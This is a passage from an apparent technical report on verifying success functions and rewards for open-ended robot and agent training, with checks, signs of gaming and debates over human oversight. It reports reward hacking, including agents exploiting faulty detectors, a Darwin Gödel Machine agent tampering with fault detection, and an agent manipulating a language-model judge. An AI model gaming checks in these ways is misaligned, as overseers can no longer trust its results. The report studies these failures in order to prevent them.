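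A judge's errors can also shift when the policy isn't trained to exploit them. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm tried to put a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model judged the result from a camera image. The judge had no influence on training, which used only successes that the simulator had confirmed. The real success rate rose from 66.8% without training to 97.0% with it.

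Guan and colleagues paid particular attention to failures where the arm was still holding the cube over the tray. The judge accepted 31.1% of these without training and 50.0% after the robot had improved. Training had removed many of the obvious cases, in which the cube was well above the tray, and left a larger share in which the rim hid the gap under the cube. In a separate test with the same camera, the judge accepted none of 160 cubes held above the rim and 148 of 160 held below it.

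An earlier set of test images did not reveal this problem. All of its held cubes were above the rim, so this judge accepted no failures from this camera. The robot's improvement still helped overall, since undetected failures of this type fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. Part of the judge's higher error rate came from how the researchers fitted the robot's controller, because refitting it without selecting successes raised the rate to 41.4%.

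*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the reward did cause the problem. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores video frames against the instruction. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed but opened the upper drawer further than the middle one. Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points and these wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of the middle drawer raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which was within the margin of error.

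Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Luo and colleagues measured the chance that it would give a random success a higher score than a random failure, and the result was 0.85. For wrong-drawer failures alone it was only 0.54, little better than a coin toss. These made up about 17% of failures, and in most of the others the robot achieved very little, which was easy to recognise. Their figures imply a chance of about 0.91 for those easier cases:

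$$0.85 \approx 0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91$$

Training made the robot do less of whatever scored badly and more of whatever scored well, including opening the wrong drawer. The same happened when the researchers moved the policies to a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials with Robometer training, but only to 10.0% with training on the simulator's record.

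Recordings from before training can still help predict failures if people compare the score of each kind of outcome with the scores of the attempts it might replace. Luo and colleagues used this comparison in a second task, stacking cubes, to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised the rate of that failure from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had picked and did not increase it in the other two.

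### Whether a separate success function avoids gaming

As Faldor and colleagues argue, keeping the success function's result out of the reward makes gaming less likely. Within a single task, this works as long as `get_success` affects neither the reward nor the end of the episode. Suppose the reward is for moving the cube, but the success function mistakenly measures the robot's distance to the zone instead of the cube's. The robot might lose the cube, still roll into the zone and pass by accident, but training would not reinforce this.

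Success functions also tend to be simpler than rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each term added to a reward to speed up learning gives the policy something new to exploit. The first cube task has a reward with four terms, while its success function makes one comparison.

The separation is weaker when the functions share code. In the first cube task, the 10-point bonus, the end of the episode and the verdict all depend on where the cube is relative to the zone. If the model had written one distance calculation for all three and measured from the robot instead of the cube, the reward would have encouraged the robot to drive into the zone without the cube, and the success function would have counted that as a success.

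Ending the episode on success can distort learning even when the code has no bug. In the first cube task, each step of delay earns the robot another survival point and, with OMNI-EPIC's discount factor of 0.997, lowers the value of the 10-point bonus by only 0.03. The longer the robot keeps the cube just outside the zone, the more reward it gets, as long as it can still finish later. A separate success function is useful here because it would correctly reject a robot that waited too long.

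When a success test ends the episode, the agent can also learn the test's mistakes. Luo and colleagues tried Robometer's published training method, which ends an attempt once the model predicts success with high confidence. In their recordings, that test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes. Training with this method raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points and success by 5.7 points.

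OMNI-EPIC's success verdict does affect later learning, because the next agent starts from the policy of the most similar task marked as learned. The system may copy a policy that passed by mistake and ignore a better one that failed by mistake. This selection is much weaker than training on a reward, because each trained policy gets only one final verdict and a run of a couple of dozen tasks leaves little time to favour policies that fool their detectors. However, allowing a second attempt after a failure increases the risk of a mistaken pass. If the false-success rate is 10% and errors are independent, an agent that never learns the task has a 19% chance of passing within two attempts.

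Selection is stronger in Eureka, which can choose among several hundred reward functions for one task, but people wrote the fitness measure it uses to choose. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a variant without this protection, in which an AI agent based on GPT-6 Astra builds the environment and the evaluator, writes the reward functions, and compares the results. The agent tries only four reward functions per task, so it has little opportunity to find one by chance that exploits the evaluator, but a longer search with the same design would carry more risk.

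The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) shows that selection alone can be enough to defeat a detector. The system searches for better coding agents by letting them modify their own code and keeping an archive of versions to build on. In one case, the search produced an agent that got a good result by interfering with the detection of a fault instead of correcting the fault. The agent could do this because it could edit code, which a simulated R2D2 can't do. Even so, keeping the success function out of the reward may not protect it when a system runs for a long time and keeps whatever passes.

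### Signs of gaming

Some patterns in training records and videos suggest that an agent may be exploiting flaws in its reward function or success detector, but each pattern can also have other causes.

| Sign | What may have happened | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Success suddenly jumps | The agent found a behaviour that always passes | It learned the last skill it needed |
| Episodes become very short | The agent triggers the success test almost at once | It became faster at the task |
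| An object never moves | The code measures from the robot or accepts the starting position | The task doesn't require moving that object |
| Reward rises but human ratings do not | The agent collects points for something other than the task | Early progress is too small for people to see |

Most of these signs also appeared in some form in the language-model experiments. The false-success rate that neared 100% within 50 steps would have looked like a sudden jump in success, and empty responses are roughly equivalent to very short episodes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes work in which one model repeatedly judged another's output, and the scores kept rising while the real quality fell.

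The point at which training reward and true performance diverge varies a lot. In two of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, this happened only after about 250 and 450 steps, so an early comparison with human ratings could have missed the problem. They also describe agents that could change their own evaluator. The agents' first attempts to cheat failed and became less common, but later attempts succeeded. A drop in suspicious behaviour therefore doesn't prove that an agent has stopped looking for a way around the test.

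Gaming can also occur without any of these signs. In the drawer experiment, the drawers moved. Human ratings of success would have risen along with the reward, because the robot was opening the middle drawer more often. To notice the problem, someone would have had to count how often the robot opened the wrong drawer.

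## Checking tasks before and after training

Training on one OMNI-EPIC task takes about an hour on two GPUs, so it makes sense to look for faults before training. The table lists the checks in the order a builder would run them, with rough estimates of the resources each one takes for a task like pushing the cube.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the code and test sizes and distances | Crashes, some impossible worlds | Programs that simulate the wrong task | Seconds |
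| Do nothing, then act at random | Tasks that start solved or that almost any movement solves | Faults that take deliberate behaviour to trigger | Seconds to minutes |
| Run a reference solution | Impossible tasks, functions that never return yes | Functions that return yes too easily | Low for software tasks, often high for robots |
| Run near-miss attempts | Functions that return yes too easily | Tricks that nobody thought of | Minutes, plus the work of writing them |
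| Compare with a second success function | Misreadings of the description | Misreadings that both functions share | A few model calls |
| Retest the trained agent with new seeds | Lucky passes | Tricks that work every time | Minutes |
| Compare both detectors on the trained agent | Tricks that pass only one detector | Tricks that pass both | Minutes |

### Code that runs and agents that do nothing

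Basic checks can remove a large share of generated tasks. *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents on generated questions, filtered 17,000 tasks down to 5,934, in part by removing those with faulty evaluation scripts. People examined 50 scripts and found two that could not run properly. Some others gave no clear verdict on an answer that cited no sources, so a success function should return "no" unless it finds a reason to return "yes".

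A program can run without errors and still describe an impossible task. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), language models generated websites for agents to practise on, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed within a limited number of steps. Fixed rules removed simple structural errors but missed defects that prevented agents from completing the task. Agents trained on the unfiltered websites learned poorly because defects in the websites caused many of their failures.

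The next check is to run an agent that does nothing. If it passes, the success function is too lenient or the task starts out solved. This happens in published benchmarks too. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) found that 40% of the airline tasks it used from Tau-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, counted as successful if the agent took no action.

One do-nothing run isn't enough to check a task if the starting positions are random. In the cube tasks, the zone covers about 28 of the platform's 2,500 square metres, so if the code places the cube and the zone independently, the cube will start inside the zone about 1% of the time. One run would almost certainly miss this, but 300 resets would have a more than 95% chance of revealing it. *SEES* tests every saved starting state with the generated success function and drops those that already pass. In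 a physics simulator, the do-nothing run should also last a whole episode, because a ball may roll into the goal by itself.

Running a random policy identifies tasks that almost any movement solves. *Code as Reward* (2024) ran each generated check on 100 random attempts and rejected it if more than a set percentage passed. A limit slightly above zero makes sense, because a robot that has to push a cube into a zone will occasionally do so by driving at random.

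### Solutions that must pass and failures that must not

Zhou and colleagues built the next two checks into the task format. Their system trains language models to use software tools, for example to handle a shop's orders. A model acting as *challenger* first explores the tools and the database. It then writes an instruction, a verification function (a success function, in this report's terms), an example solution and three failure cases. The failure cases are nearly correct attempts that should fail, such as exchanging the right item for the wrong replacement. A program runs all the code and keeps the task only if the solution passes and every failure case fails. Otherwise, the challenger receives the error message and can revise its work.

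Zhou and colleagues compared three levels of filtering, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weights model, as the challenger.

| What the task had to satisfy | Share of tasks kept |
|---|---|
| The verification function runs | 47.7% |
| It also accepts the example solution | 9.5% |
| It also rejects all three failure cases | 5.2% |

One of the researchers then labelled 50 attempts at tasks from each version. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks but increased false successes, because functions that accept everything always pass the solution test. If 4% of the functions that run are like this, for example, and the test keeps about one task in five overall, their share rises to about 20%. Adding the failure cases reduced false successes in the sample to zero, but with at most 50 failed attempts in the sample, the true rate could still be 6% or more.

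Many false failures remained, mostly because the instruction left out information the agent needed. For example, an instruction might ask for the return of "one of my latest orders" without naming the order. The example solution still passes because the challenger wrote it for the intended order.

Llama-3.1-8B then trained on 800 of its own tasks, and its average success rate on four sets of existing test tasks rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the same model proposed tasks and judged the attempts by reading them, reached 12.9%. The two methods differ in several ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the filters. Success on web browsing tasks rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, which accounts for more than 60% of the total gain, while success on airline tasks rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%.

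The main experiment trained the model only on attempts that passed, so a false success gave it a bad example to imitate, which is worse than the attempt wasted by a false failure. This makes the failure cases especially useful, but they also cause more proposed tasks to be rejected. At a pass rate of 5.2%, the challenger needs about 19 proposals for each task it keeps. The filter also made the difficulty of the small model's tasks more uniform, but had little such effect on tasks from a 70-billion-parameter model. In a separate comparison on calculation tasks, 800 tasks that the researchers built from hand-written examples and inspected gave better results than 800 of the model's own.

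### Testing the cube task

The faulty success function in the second cube task measures the robot's distance from the zone instead of the cube's. Four scripted attempts show which tests would reveal this error, assuming the system checks success at the end of the episode.

| Scripted attempt | Correct verdict | Verdict of the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stands still, with both robot and cube outside the zone | No | No |
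| The robot pushes the cube to the middle of the zone and stops | Yes | Yes |
| The robot enters the zone without the cube | No | **Yes** |
| The robot pushes the cube into the zone and drives away | Yes | **No** |

The do-nothing test and an ordinary reference solution would both miss the fault. When the robot pushes the cube to the middle of the zone, it stays close behind the cube, so it ends up inside the zone too. Sending the robot into the zone without the cube exposes the fault.

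Three failure cases might not have been enough either. A model could have written cases in which the robot stops short, falls off the platform, or pushes the cube the wrong way. The faulty function would correctly reject all three because the robot ends up outside the zone each time.

Near misses can also reveal a smaller fault in the first cube task. The description requires the whole cube to be inside the zone, but the success function checks only that the cube's centre is within 3 metres of the zone's centre. A cube centred 2.9 metres away would pass with about half of it outside. For a 2-metre cube to fit inside the circle at any angle, its centre would have to be within $3-\sqrt{2} \approx 1.6$ metres.

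The easiest way to create near misses is to spoil one part of a correct solution. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating success functions, removed the last action that changed a database, stopped a script early, or damaged one output file. *Gaia2* (2026) also makes changes that should leave the solution valid. For the cube, such a change could be approaching from another side or leaving the zone afterwards.

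*Mutation testing* helps show whether there are enough of these attempts. A tester changes one condition in the success function and runs all the attempts again. If no verdict changes, the attempts could not have caught that mistake. In the cube task, the tester could take a correct function and replace the cube's position with the robot's. The first two attempts in the table would give the same verdicts as before, so the tester would know that those two were not enough.

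Scripts check only for the tricks their writers think of. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers also ran an agent to find tasks open to reward hacking, and removed every task it hacked. A similar test for a simulated robot would be to train it briefly with the success verdict as the reward, then inspect what it learned. This takes more compute than a script, but it searches for loopholes the way a learning agent would.

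### A second success function written from the description

Another way to find mistakes is to have a second person or model write a success function from the task description without seeing the first one. The writer also needs the simulator's documentation and the names of the objects. A tester then runs both functions on every scripted attempt and investigates any disagreement. In *LARG, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (2023), by contrast, a language model writes a test for a robot's reward function with that function's code in the prompt, so it can easily copy the error the test is meant to find.

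*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models write functions that check whether an attempt at a task succeeded. It gave 19 models the instructions and software environments of 222 tasks and ran the resulting functions on 4,993 hidden attempts, which included alternative correct solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate attacks. Depending on the model, the functions accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, and its functions accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones.

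A second function that rejects a third of all correct solutions would raise too many false alarms to be useful. However, in a separate set of functions from GPT-6 Astra, roughly a third rejected every attempt they received, and these caused more than 93% of the false rejections. Running the reference solution immediately identifies these functions. By a rough calculation from these figures, the remaining functions would accept about 97% of valid solutions and about 8% of invalid ones. False successes become the more common error after this filter, so the near misses are still necessary.

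The models had tested many of these functions themselves. In some cases, the model tried only solutions that its own mistaken rule allowed. In others, it never got a correct solution to pass and submitted the function anyway, sometimes because it had used up its budget for running code. Yin and colleagues recommend setting aside part of that budget for testing the final version and trying more than one correct solution.

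Adding more conditions is a poor way to fix an unreliable success check. Zhang and colleagues gave a model a library of domain rules, a list of the evidence its checking function would receive, and advice on writing fair tests. The advice included making each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. Without the advice, the model added more conditions and rejected more correct attempts. On one customer-service benchmark, its agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

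When two functions disagree, someone has to compare the disputed attempt with the description to find out which function is wrong. If the description is ambiguous, both functions may be reasonable, and the right fix is to rewrite the description.

### What carries over to physics simulation

Most of this evidence comes from agents that use software, where many tasks end in a change to a database. For these tasks, a reference solution can be a few lines of code that make the same change every time. A reference solution for a robot needs a controller that steers, pushes and corrects course from many starting positions, and writing one can be almost as hard as solving the task.

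It helps to test the success function and the feasibility of the task separately. To test the function, a script can place the cube and robot where they should be at the end, without any driving. The same method makes near misses easy to create. Resetting positions may not be enough, because *SEES* also has to restore details such as timers and whether an appliance is on. A function that depends on the order of events, such as pulling a lever before entering a room, needs a recording or a script of the whole sequence.

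Checking feasibility still requires a robot that moves under its own power. The builder can control it with a simple script, a policy from a related task, or a person using the keyboard interface that Faldor and colleagues built. Failure is weak evidence that the task is impossible. *FactorSim* (2024) tested generated robot tasks with a scripted agent and counted a task as complete if the agent could collect 99% of the reward in half its attempts. The agent often failed at the valid task of filling a container with balls because the balls rolled out of its view.

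A scripted reference controller can also succeed where the agent can't. It may read the zone's exact position from the simulator, while the agent has to find the zone with its camera. If the zone isn't visible, the agent lacks information it needs. The controller should therefore use the agent's own observations where possible.

Checks at this level add little to the cost of a robot task. *SCALECUA* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that operate computers, reports that each accepted task takes about 222 seconds and one dollar, including rule checks, review by a language model and a trial run. Physics tasks would probably cost more because of the controllers, but failed training runs are also expensive.

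*ProgAgent* (2026) has a separate agent write and run its own solution to each software task. After repairs, the system tests how often models solve the tasks and keeps only those with a success rate above zero and below 80%. This filter removed 35 of 250 tasks. A rate of zero can mean a task is impossible or just too hard, so an open-ended system should keep such tasks for later inspection instead of treating them all as faulty.

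### Retesting the trained agent

OMNI-EPIC judges a trained policy only once, so the result can depend on luck. A policy that succeeds half the time has a 50% chance of passing. If it had to succeed in at least eight of ten new attempts, its chance would fall to about 5%, while a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would have a 93% chance.

The new attempts should use starting states that were not used to train or choose the policy. In one experiment, *SEES* divided each task's 50 starting states into 20 for training, 15 for deciding whether to keep an updated policy, and 15 for the final test. It ran the policy from each test state with five random seeds. Those five runs are less informative than runs from five different starting states would be, because the objects start in the same places each time.

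Testing with new seeds will not expose a trick that works every time, such as entering the zone without the cube. The builder therefore needs to run the second success function, or a visual judge, on the same attempts. Recording the full simulator state makes this easier and lets people test an improved detector later without running the robot again.

It also helps to compare how often the two detectors disagree before and after training. If they disagree on 3% of an untrained robot's attempts and 40% of a trained robot's, the robot has probably found something that only one of them accepts. *Gaia2* reports that during one training experiment, an agent learned to write text that led the checking system's language model to accept wrong answers. Adding another check stopped the behaviour.

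Some systems combine code checks with a language model's judgment from the start. *Agent World Model* (2026) compared checking by code, by a language-model judge, and by a judge that also received the code's report on database changes. Training with the third method gave the best results overall. Code alone sometimes rejected good attempts because the generated environment had faults. A single combined verdict hides disagreements between the code and the judge, so an auditor would want the system to save both verdicts.

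A simple rule is to mark a task as learned only if both detectors accept at least eight of ten new attempts, and as failed only if both reject most of them. All other tasks go on a disputed list. The task generator does not see this list, and no new agent inherits a policy from it. The list will contain some good tasks, and leaving them out may slow the curriculum, but that is usually less harmful than building on a skill that no agent has.

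Even this rule will miss some mistakes, so a builder needs to know what each verdict influenced. The *SEES* registry stores each policy's version, the tasks that contributed to it, the source of its starting states, its reward definition and its test results. Yin and colleagues link every verdict to the attempt and the version of the function that judged it. An OMNI-EPIC archive would also need to record the ten tasks shown to the generator and the policy the new agent started from.

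If someone later reverses a verdict, these two kinds of record call for different responses. A policy usually has one parent, so the builder can find its descendants and retest them. They may still be good, since each trained on its own task. Influence through prompts spreads much more widely. Once an archive holds 20 tasks, each new proposal draws on half of them, so almost every later task may have some connection to the mistake. Correcting the label and reviewing the nearest descendants is more practical than deleting every connected task.

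### When two checks share a mistake

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of faulty tasks. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same task 1% of the time, since $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. If they always miss the same tasks, the second adds nothing and the rate stays at 10%. Between these extremes,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = 0.01 + 0.09\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0.3 already gives 3.7%, nearly four times the rate for independent checks.

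Two checks by the same model can easily share mistakes, even in separate sessions. One task in *VerifierBench* involved counting office items in a shop, and a function that GPT-6 Astra wrote left headphones out of its list. Two other functions that the model wrote for this task and a similar one also left them out, so a second check by the same model could have missed the error.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in engineering calculations. In 28.5% of failed submissions that the models had tested themselves, the program and the reference calculation shared an error or an unproven assumption. This sample includes only failures, so the figure does not measure the correlation between checks in general.

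Switching to another model helps only if the new model makes different mistakes. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five language models as judges of customer-service conversations, some of which ended with an agent claiming to have done something it had not. At best, a judge had a 65% chance of rating a false claim as more suspicious than a real success, compared with 50% for guessing. Although the judges were different models, they tended to trust the same misleading evidence, the agent's confident closing message.

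Giving a second check different evidence is at least as valuable as using a different model for it, so it makes sense to pair code with a visual judge. A person who hasn't seen either detector can also write near misses to test them. To estimate how often two checks miss the same faults, a builder can put known faults into a set of tasks and count how many both checks miss. The estimate will be too low if those faults are easier to spot than real ones.

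### Adding an outside benchmark

All these checks concern individual tasks. To measure whether the training as a whole taught anything useful, people can use an *outside benchmark*, which is a set of tests that people write and never show to the task-writing model. Eurekaverse's 20 hand-designed obstacle courses are an example. The tests stay the same, so people can compare runs, and a faulty generated success function can't raise the score directly.

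Zhou and colleagues' results show how outside tests can correct a misleading impression from the generated tasks. When Llama-3.1-8B made more attempts at the same 200 generated calculation tasks, its success rate on those tasks rose, but its results on the outside tests got slightly worse. With 800 tasks, both improved.

Outside benchmarks need checking too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and excluded 45 because the original success tests had confirmed faults. In 35 of these, the program that read the results counted skipped tests as passes. Builders should run at least the do-nothing test and a reference solution on every benchmark task. They should also keep part of the benchmark unused until the end, because choosing between versions of a system by benchmark score gradually fits the system to those tests.

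A good benchmark score doesn't show that the success functions of newly invented tasks are correct. A robot could improve on a benchmark of driving and pushing even if a quarter of the tasks in its archive were false successes, as long as the rest taught it enough. If the generator then invents a task with a moving bridge, a benchmark without bridges can't show whether that task's `get_success` is correct. A poor score is also ambiguous, since the agent may have learned its generated tasks well but those tasks may have had little in common with the benchmark.

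## Keeping the generated tasks close to what people want

One task from OMNI-EPIC's run without training is a search-and-rescue mission. A box half a metre wide and a metre tall represents a person on the upper floor of a building. The robot must find the box, attach a virtual tether to it and bring it to rest within 2 metres of the entrance. The description includes a small penalty for hitting obstacles but no limit on how hard the robot may pull or bump the person. A robot that dragged the box down the stairs at full speed would complete the task as described, so a correct success function would return "yes".

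The checks in the previous section would probably miss this fault, because they compare the code and the robot's behaviour with the description, and both could match it. To find the fault, someone has to compare the description with the reason for wanting a rescue robot.

### What ties OMNI-EPIC to human purposes

The people who built OMNI-EPIC influence its tasks mainly through three seed descriptions, the instructions in the task prompt, and the interest judge.

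The seeds (a bridge to cross, stairs to climb and a ball to kick) give the model examples of task descriptions and give the agents some first skills, but they contain no information about what the skills are for. They also have less influence as a run goes on. Early prompts have little else to draw on, but once a run has added 200 tasks, the random pick at the start of each cycle is a seed only about 1.5% of the time, though a seed can still reach the prompt as a neighbour of another task. The worked examples of environment code keep their influence longer because every request for a new task includes them, but they show the model how to build boats and doors, which has little to do with what people need.

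Two instructions in the task prompt directly concern human purposes. One lists usefulness to people among the ways a task can be interesting, but a new or surprising task qualifies without being useful. The other requires every task design to do no harm and fit human values and ethics, but it is so general that Claude has to decide what it means each time. The prompts for writing and repairing the code don't repeat this requirement, and Faldor and colleagues describe no later step that checks for it.

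Claude didn't reliably follow even the much plainer ban on picking things up, as the construction-site cleanup (Task 76) shows. The run without training counted every task as learned, which may have made such lapses more likely, because once one pick-up task was in the archive, later prompts could present it as something the robot had mastered. A simple filter, or a person skimming the descriptions, could have caught Task 76, but a task that conflicts with human values in a subtler way would be harder to notice.

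The interest judge can discard a task, so it has more control over the tasks than an instruction does. But its prompt lists five reasons to accept a task, any one of which is enough, and doesn't mention harm. Based on that prompt alone, GPT-4o should accept a pointless or cruel task if it is new or fun to watch. GPT-4o's training might lead it to object anyway, but that would need testing before anyone relied on it.

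There is good evidence that interest judges help agents learn more. In the Crafter experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that agents learned 82 tasks of all kinds with the judge and 55 without it. They also built an "oracle" judge with the interesting tasks specified in advance, and the language-model judge did almost as well. This shows that a model can apply a distinction people have already drawn, in this case mostly between a task and its repetitions, but in an open-ended run nobody has drawn it beforehand.

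OMNI-EPIC's results can't show whether its judge's choices match what people want, because the progress measure, ANNECS-OMNI, also relies on a language model to judge what is interesting. People in the user study judged only whether the robot had completed its tasks, not whether the tasks were worth learning.

Zhang and colleagues expect any interest judge to fail eventually if a system optimises against it. A task generator fine-tuned for the judge's approval might learn to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting but people don't. This pressure is weak in OMNI-EPIC because it doesn't train Claude on the judge's answers. It would be much stronger in a system that rewarded its generator for each approval.

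### How much freedom the model should have

One possible response to these weaknesses is to restrict the model to a list of approved tasks. The usual objection is that people cannot list the useful stepping stones in advance. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) point out in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that AI researchers overlooked the potential of deep neural networks for many years. A research community that explores several approaches at once is less likely to lose such an idea.

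Ecoffet and colleagues' larger example is natural evolution, which favours organisms that survive and reproduce. That pressure seems to have nothing to do with general intelligence, yet it produced human intelligence. People have also moved away from it by using birth control and pursuing art, justice and friendship for their own sake, and Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value depends on this departure. A system held tightly to its designers' first objective could not depart from it in this way, and if the objective was slightly wrong, a powerful system might do great damage by following it.

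However, evolution is a weak guide for builders. It is a single case, took billions of years, and produced much that no designer would want. Ecoffet and colleagues give examples of people losing control of living systems. "Killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production, and cane toads damaged Australian ecosystems without solving the problem people released them to solve. But people have bred tame foxes in about 30 generations, so the products of an open-ended process can sometimes respond well to later selection.

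Free exploration can also waste resources. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) cites FunSearch, which needed about a million iterations to discover a useful rule for packing items into bins. A FunSearch iteration takes much less compute than an OMNI-EPIC task. A million OMNI-EPIC tasks, at an hour of training each, would occupy that system's two GPUs for about 114 years.

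Sheth and colleagues base their case for tighter limits mainly on the fact that the system keeps changing. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from an artifact $A$, such as a generated task, and let $\epsilon$ be the most harm that people will accept. Approval at one time can then fail to cover what comes later:

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

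Here the artifact at time $t'$ is acceptable, but a later one, at $t^*$, is not. The formula shows that this can happen but not how often, so it is a stronger reason for continued checking than for any particular limit.

They suggest that designers could keep exploration close to behaviour they know to be safe, limit how much one artifact may differ from the last, or write rules that the system must never break. A limit on each step would give people time to notice a change, but it wouldn't keep the tasks near their starting point. If each new task may move a distance $\delta$ from its parent, a chain of 100 tasks can move up to $100\delta$.

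Sheth and colleagues also describe speed, novelty and safety as a triangle, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They support this with examples but don't measure it. The claim is plausible for a system that already uses its checks well, but a careless system could probably become safer without losing much speed or novelty, for instance by filtering out tasks that the robot's body cannot do.

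The argument against limits is that they may not work, or may remove the benefits along with the risks. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. One supports every kind of basic research and shares all its findings. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and what they may tell each other. Ecoffet and colleagues expect the controlled society to make much less progress, but the open one might also spread knowledge of new weapons. They don't choose between the two and offer few confident recommendations.

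Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want to restrict open-ended research in general. They would allow more exploration in art and games than in robotics or medicine, and they want developers to state the balance openly. So the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Clune co-wrote both the 2020 paper and OMNI-EPIC.

If people can recognise a useful stepping stone when they see one, reviewing tasks after the model proposes them loses little, even though nobody could have listed those tasks beforehand. Otherwise, reviewers who judge whether a task is useful will reject the odd-looking tasks that the extra freedom was meant to allow. It is probably better to ask them whether a task is harmful, impossible or a trivial copy.

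An unwanted task for a simulated R2D2 mostly wastes an hour of computing time. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks to come from unexpected failures when agents move from simulation to the real world. A builder can therefore let an agent practise a fairly wide range of tasks in simulation and be much stricter about which policies may control a physical robot.

### Ways for people to stay involved

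People can influence the tasks before, during or after generation, and each method leaves the model a different amount of freedom.

| Method | What people decide | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target skills | What the agent must be able to do at the end | The steps towards the target may not help |
| Approval of task families | Which broad kinds of task the model may write | An approved kind can contain an unwanted task |
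| Preference comparisons | Which of two tasks is better | Both tasks may be worthless |
| Random audits | Whether a sample of finished tasks was acceptable | The agent has already trained on them |

*CRAFT* (2025) uses a fixed target. People describe a task for several robots or robot arms, such as lifting a pot with two arms, and a language model divides it into a curriculum of steps, such as approaching the pot, grasping it and lifting it. The model's first attempt can be too simple, too long or badly matched to the target, so CRAFT has it write several curricula and then refine them. A fixed target gives people a clear final test, though it doesn't make every step useful. This approach suits builders who already know which skill they need, but it does little searching for skills that nobody thought of.

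Approving families of tasks gives the model more freedom. A person could approve a few broad groups of OMNI-EPIC's tasks in an afternoon, such as kicking balls or delivering objects, and the system could wait for a decision whenever a proposal fell outside them. However, the rescue mission could easily pass as a delivery task, because this method controls the general subject and leaves the details to the model.

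With preference comparisons, people see two descriptions and choose the one they would rather have the robot learn. A common way to turn such choices into scores is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the scores of the two tasks. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. The comparisons can show that pushing a cube is better than circling it, but not that either is worth an hour of training. Giving people a "neither" option would help.

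Asking people about every task is expensive, so Ecoffet and colleagues suggested training a model on human preferences and using it to guide the search. They cite earlier work in which human selection made a search for novelty more efficient, but leave open whether it would also make the results safer. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar approach called *Open-Endedness with Human Feedback*, in which people would rate the interest judge's answers and developers would fine-tune the judge on those ratings as often as necessary. Without repeated fine-tuning, the judge would be used on more and more tasks unlike those that people had rated.

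### Experiments with human feedback

Several recent systems include human input at different points. *AURA* (2025) has language models write training curricula for robots from a user's request. It stores the user's feedback along with the training results, and later runs can draw on both.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes two language models that train together, one writing questions and the other answering them. The question writer sees up to five human-written examples at a time, and the answering model also trains on human examples, which carry extra weight. Both models therefore keep seeing human examples throughout training, whereas OMNI-EPIC's seeds gradually lose their influence.

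Human feedback can also improve the reward for a task that people have already chosen. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Text2Reward, which revises model-written reward code after human feedback. Its rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks. The method helps an agent learn a given task but doesn't help a generator choose the next one.

Measuring how much human feedback contributes to a system requires comparing the same system with and without it. *Trace2World* (2026) includes such a comparison, but for feedback from the learning agent rather than from people. The experiment continued training one app-using agent in separate branches, including one where the task generator received information about the agent's performance and one where it did not. A task counted as informative if the agent's rewards varied enough over four attempts.

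In two batches of tasks, 76.8% and 75.3% were informative with feedback, compared with 47.9% and 44.0% without it. On a separate benchmark, the agent succeeded 25.2% of the time with feedback and 22.2% without it. The feedback helped the generator find tasks of suitable difficulty, but these results don't measure whether anyone wanted those tasks, because a pointless task can also be suitably difficult.

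The same design would work for human feedback. A builder could copy one partly finished run, add people's preferences to the prompts in some copies, and give every copy the same amount of training. People who didn't know which copy a task came from would then rate the tasks, and the builder would test the agents on an outside benchmark. Each condition would need several copies, because OMNI-EPIC's runs diverged even from identical seeds. Until good comparisons like this exist, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and builders shouldn't count on preferences alone to keep a curriculum on course.

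### How many tasks to review

An audit can find problems even when nobody knows how well the other methods are working. A reviewer picks tasks at random, reads each description, watches the recording, and asks both whether the task was acceptable and whether the verdict was right. If a share $p$ of a large archive is unwanted or wrongly scored, the chance of finding at least one such task in $n$ reviews is

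$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

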